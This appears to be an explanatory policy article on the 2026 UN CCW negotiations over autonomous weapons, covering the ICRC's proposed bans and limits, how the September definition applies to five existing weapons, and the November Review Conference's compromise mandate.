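None of these limits is numerical. A commander could describe a search area of either 10 or 100 square kilometres as limited, although the larger one is far more likely to produce a false match. The ICRC accepts this lack of precision because the details depend on the attack, and it says the measures reflect what armed forces already do.

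The measure on deactivation is also weaker than it first appears, because it lets states choose between an off switch and a self-destruct mechanism. A munition that nobody can recall could comply by destroying itself when its search time ends. Self-destruction would keep it from staying dangerous for days, but would not let anyone stop a mistaken attack. Article 36 warned in 2024 against treating such mechanisms as a solution in themselves.

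In the final week, the chair's suggestions left out one of the measures, a limit on the number of engagements. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked him to restore it, but it is not clear whether he did. A limit on area does not replace a limit on engagements, because a weapon with 20 munitions could repeat the same mistake 20 times within a small area.

After delegates adopted the report, France said it lacked, among other things, limits on a weapon's ability to change its mission parameters. Türkiye had commented on a paragraph about mission parameters only hours before the adoption, so delegates probably cut or weakened it that night. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama said the report lacked ethical considerations and some guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice.

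The chair had already removed a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In the 3 September transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have turned existing duties into recommendations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but still supported the text as a basis for further work.

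### What the ICRC wants to add

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects and those that target people. For all others, it wants limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and enough human supervision for someone to intervene where the situation requires it.

The experts' draft already prohibited the use of weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked for two additions. One would prohibit any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict the targets of other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

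The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It might attack civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups or criminals would acquire such weapons.

The restriction to objects that are military by nature addresses a different risk, that a target will regain legal protection before the weapon strikes. An army may use a civilian bus to carry soldiers in the morning and return it to its owner by noon. A weapon released that morning to hit such a bus could strike it in the afternoon, when the law protects it again. A tank is very unlikely to become a civilian vehicle in those few hours.

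This restriction would remove many of the hardest cases, but a sensor could still mistake a tractor for a tank. The restriction also would not protect people beside a real tank, so the limits on area and time would still be necessary. The ban on targeting people depends on what triggers the weapon, not on who dies, so an autonomous weapon could still attack a tank with its crew inside.

At the preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate said that existing humanitarian law fully applies, that he saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The ICRC thought the July draft was already strong enough for states to begin negotiating a treaty, even without the additions it had proposed.

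### Five existing weapons

The table applies the September definition and the ICRC's additions to five weapons. Meeting the definition does not make a weapon illegal, because most of the text concerns how armed forces may use such weapons.

| Weapon | Inside the September definition? | Effect of the ICRC's two additions |
|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper with laser-guided missiles | No, because people choose each target and guide the missile | None |
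| Phalanx | Yes, because it can select and fire at targets by itself | Allowed against missiles, within the other limits |
| Harpy | Yes, because planners specify a type of radar and the munition picks one | Allowed against military radars, within the other limits |
| Kargu-2 | Unclear, because its maker's accounts of what it can do conflict | Banned if it selects targets itself and its target profile represents people |
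| Influence sea mine | Probably, because nobody intervenes and the exclusion for mines has gone | Hard to use lawfully where merchant ships resemble warships |

Phalanx would fall inside the definition even while its crew fire it by hand, because the definition depends on what the gun can do. *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), an American statement to the talks, instead classifies a weapon by how it is used. The same missile counts as semi-autonomous when an operator picks a particular tank, and as autonomous when the operator fires it to loiter and find one.

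The September text can be read two ways when applied to that missile. The missile can find tanks by itself, which puts it inside the definition. But the provision on a specific group of targets depends on what people decided for a particular attack, so the missile may fall outside the definition whenever an operator picks the tank. The chair asked states to read the provisions together and consistently, which leaves room for both readings. The United States praised the definition as flexible and clear, perhaps because it can still read its own approach into the text.

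The Kargu-2 raises the same problem and a practical one. If the test is what a weapon can do, inspectors would not need to know how anyone used the drone in Libya, but they would need to examine its software. But Türkiye stated that the text should not require states to share source code.

The status of mines is uncertain for another reason. An influence mine arguably identifies a ship from its sensor readings, but it is hard to say the same of a contact mine. The December draft lets states exclude "certain types of systems" later, and they may well exclude mines, which have their own treaties.

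### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members hold a Review Conference every five years, and the latest had to decide what to do with the experts' text. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also proposed formal negotiations.

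In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate based on the text, including 66 CCW members, just over half of the total. By November, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press.

Other governments had wanted a slower process. At the preparatory meeting in September, the United States asked for several more years, more meetings and subgroups on technical and legal questions. India wanted enough time to keep deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology. Austria had already argued against such requests, saying that another round of discussion without a clear aim would not settle the open questions.

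The conference closed in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead. The group of experts has two years to do this. It can also recommend a legal form for the instrument, including a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

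The new mandate goes further than the previous one, under which the experts only had to formulate elements. But the members have not promised to make the result binding, and any of them can still block it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said the way to a binding treaty remained open. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted such a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

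A month earlier, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had approved a resolution that included a call to negotiate an instrument. According to the ICRC, 163 states supported that call. Since the CCW has 128 members, at least 35 of those states have no vote in its decisions. The First Committee majority also cannot overrule a CCW member that objects in Geneva.

Supporters of a treaty could therefore negotiate it somewhere else. In 2024, Article 36 urged them to find a forum where no state can block progress, and suggested that interest in the General Assembly offered a way forward. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the talks outside the CCW, because separate processes could deepen the divisions. South Korea stressed that all the major states need to stay involved. A treaty made elsewhere could contain the ICRC's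 bans without Russia's consent, but it would not bind Russia, the United States or Israel unless they chose to join.
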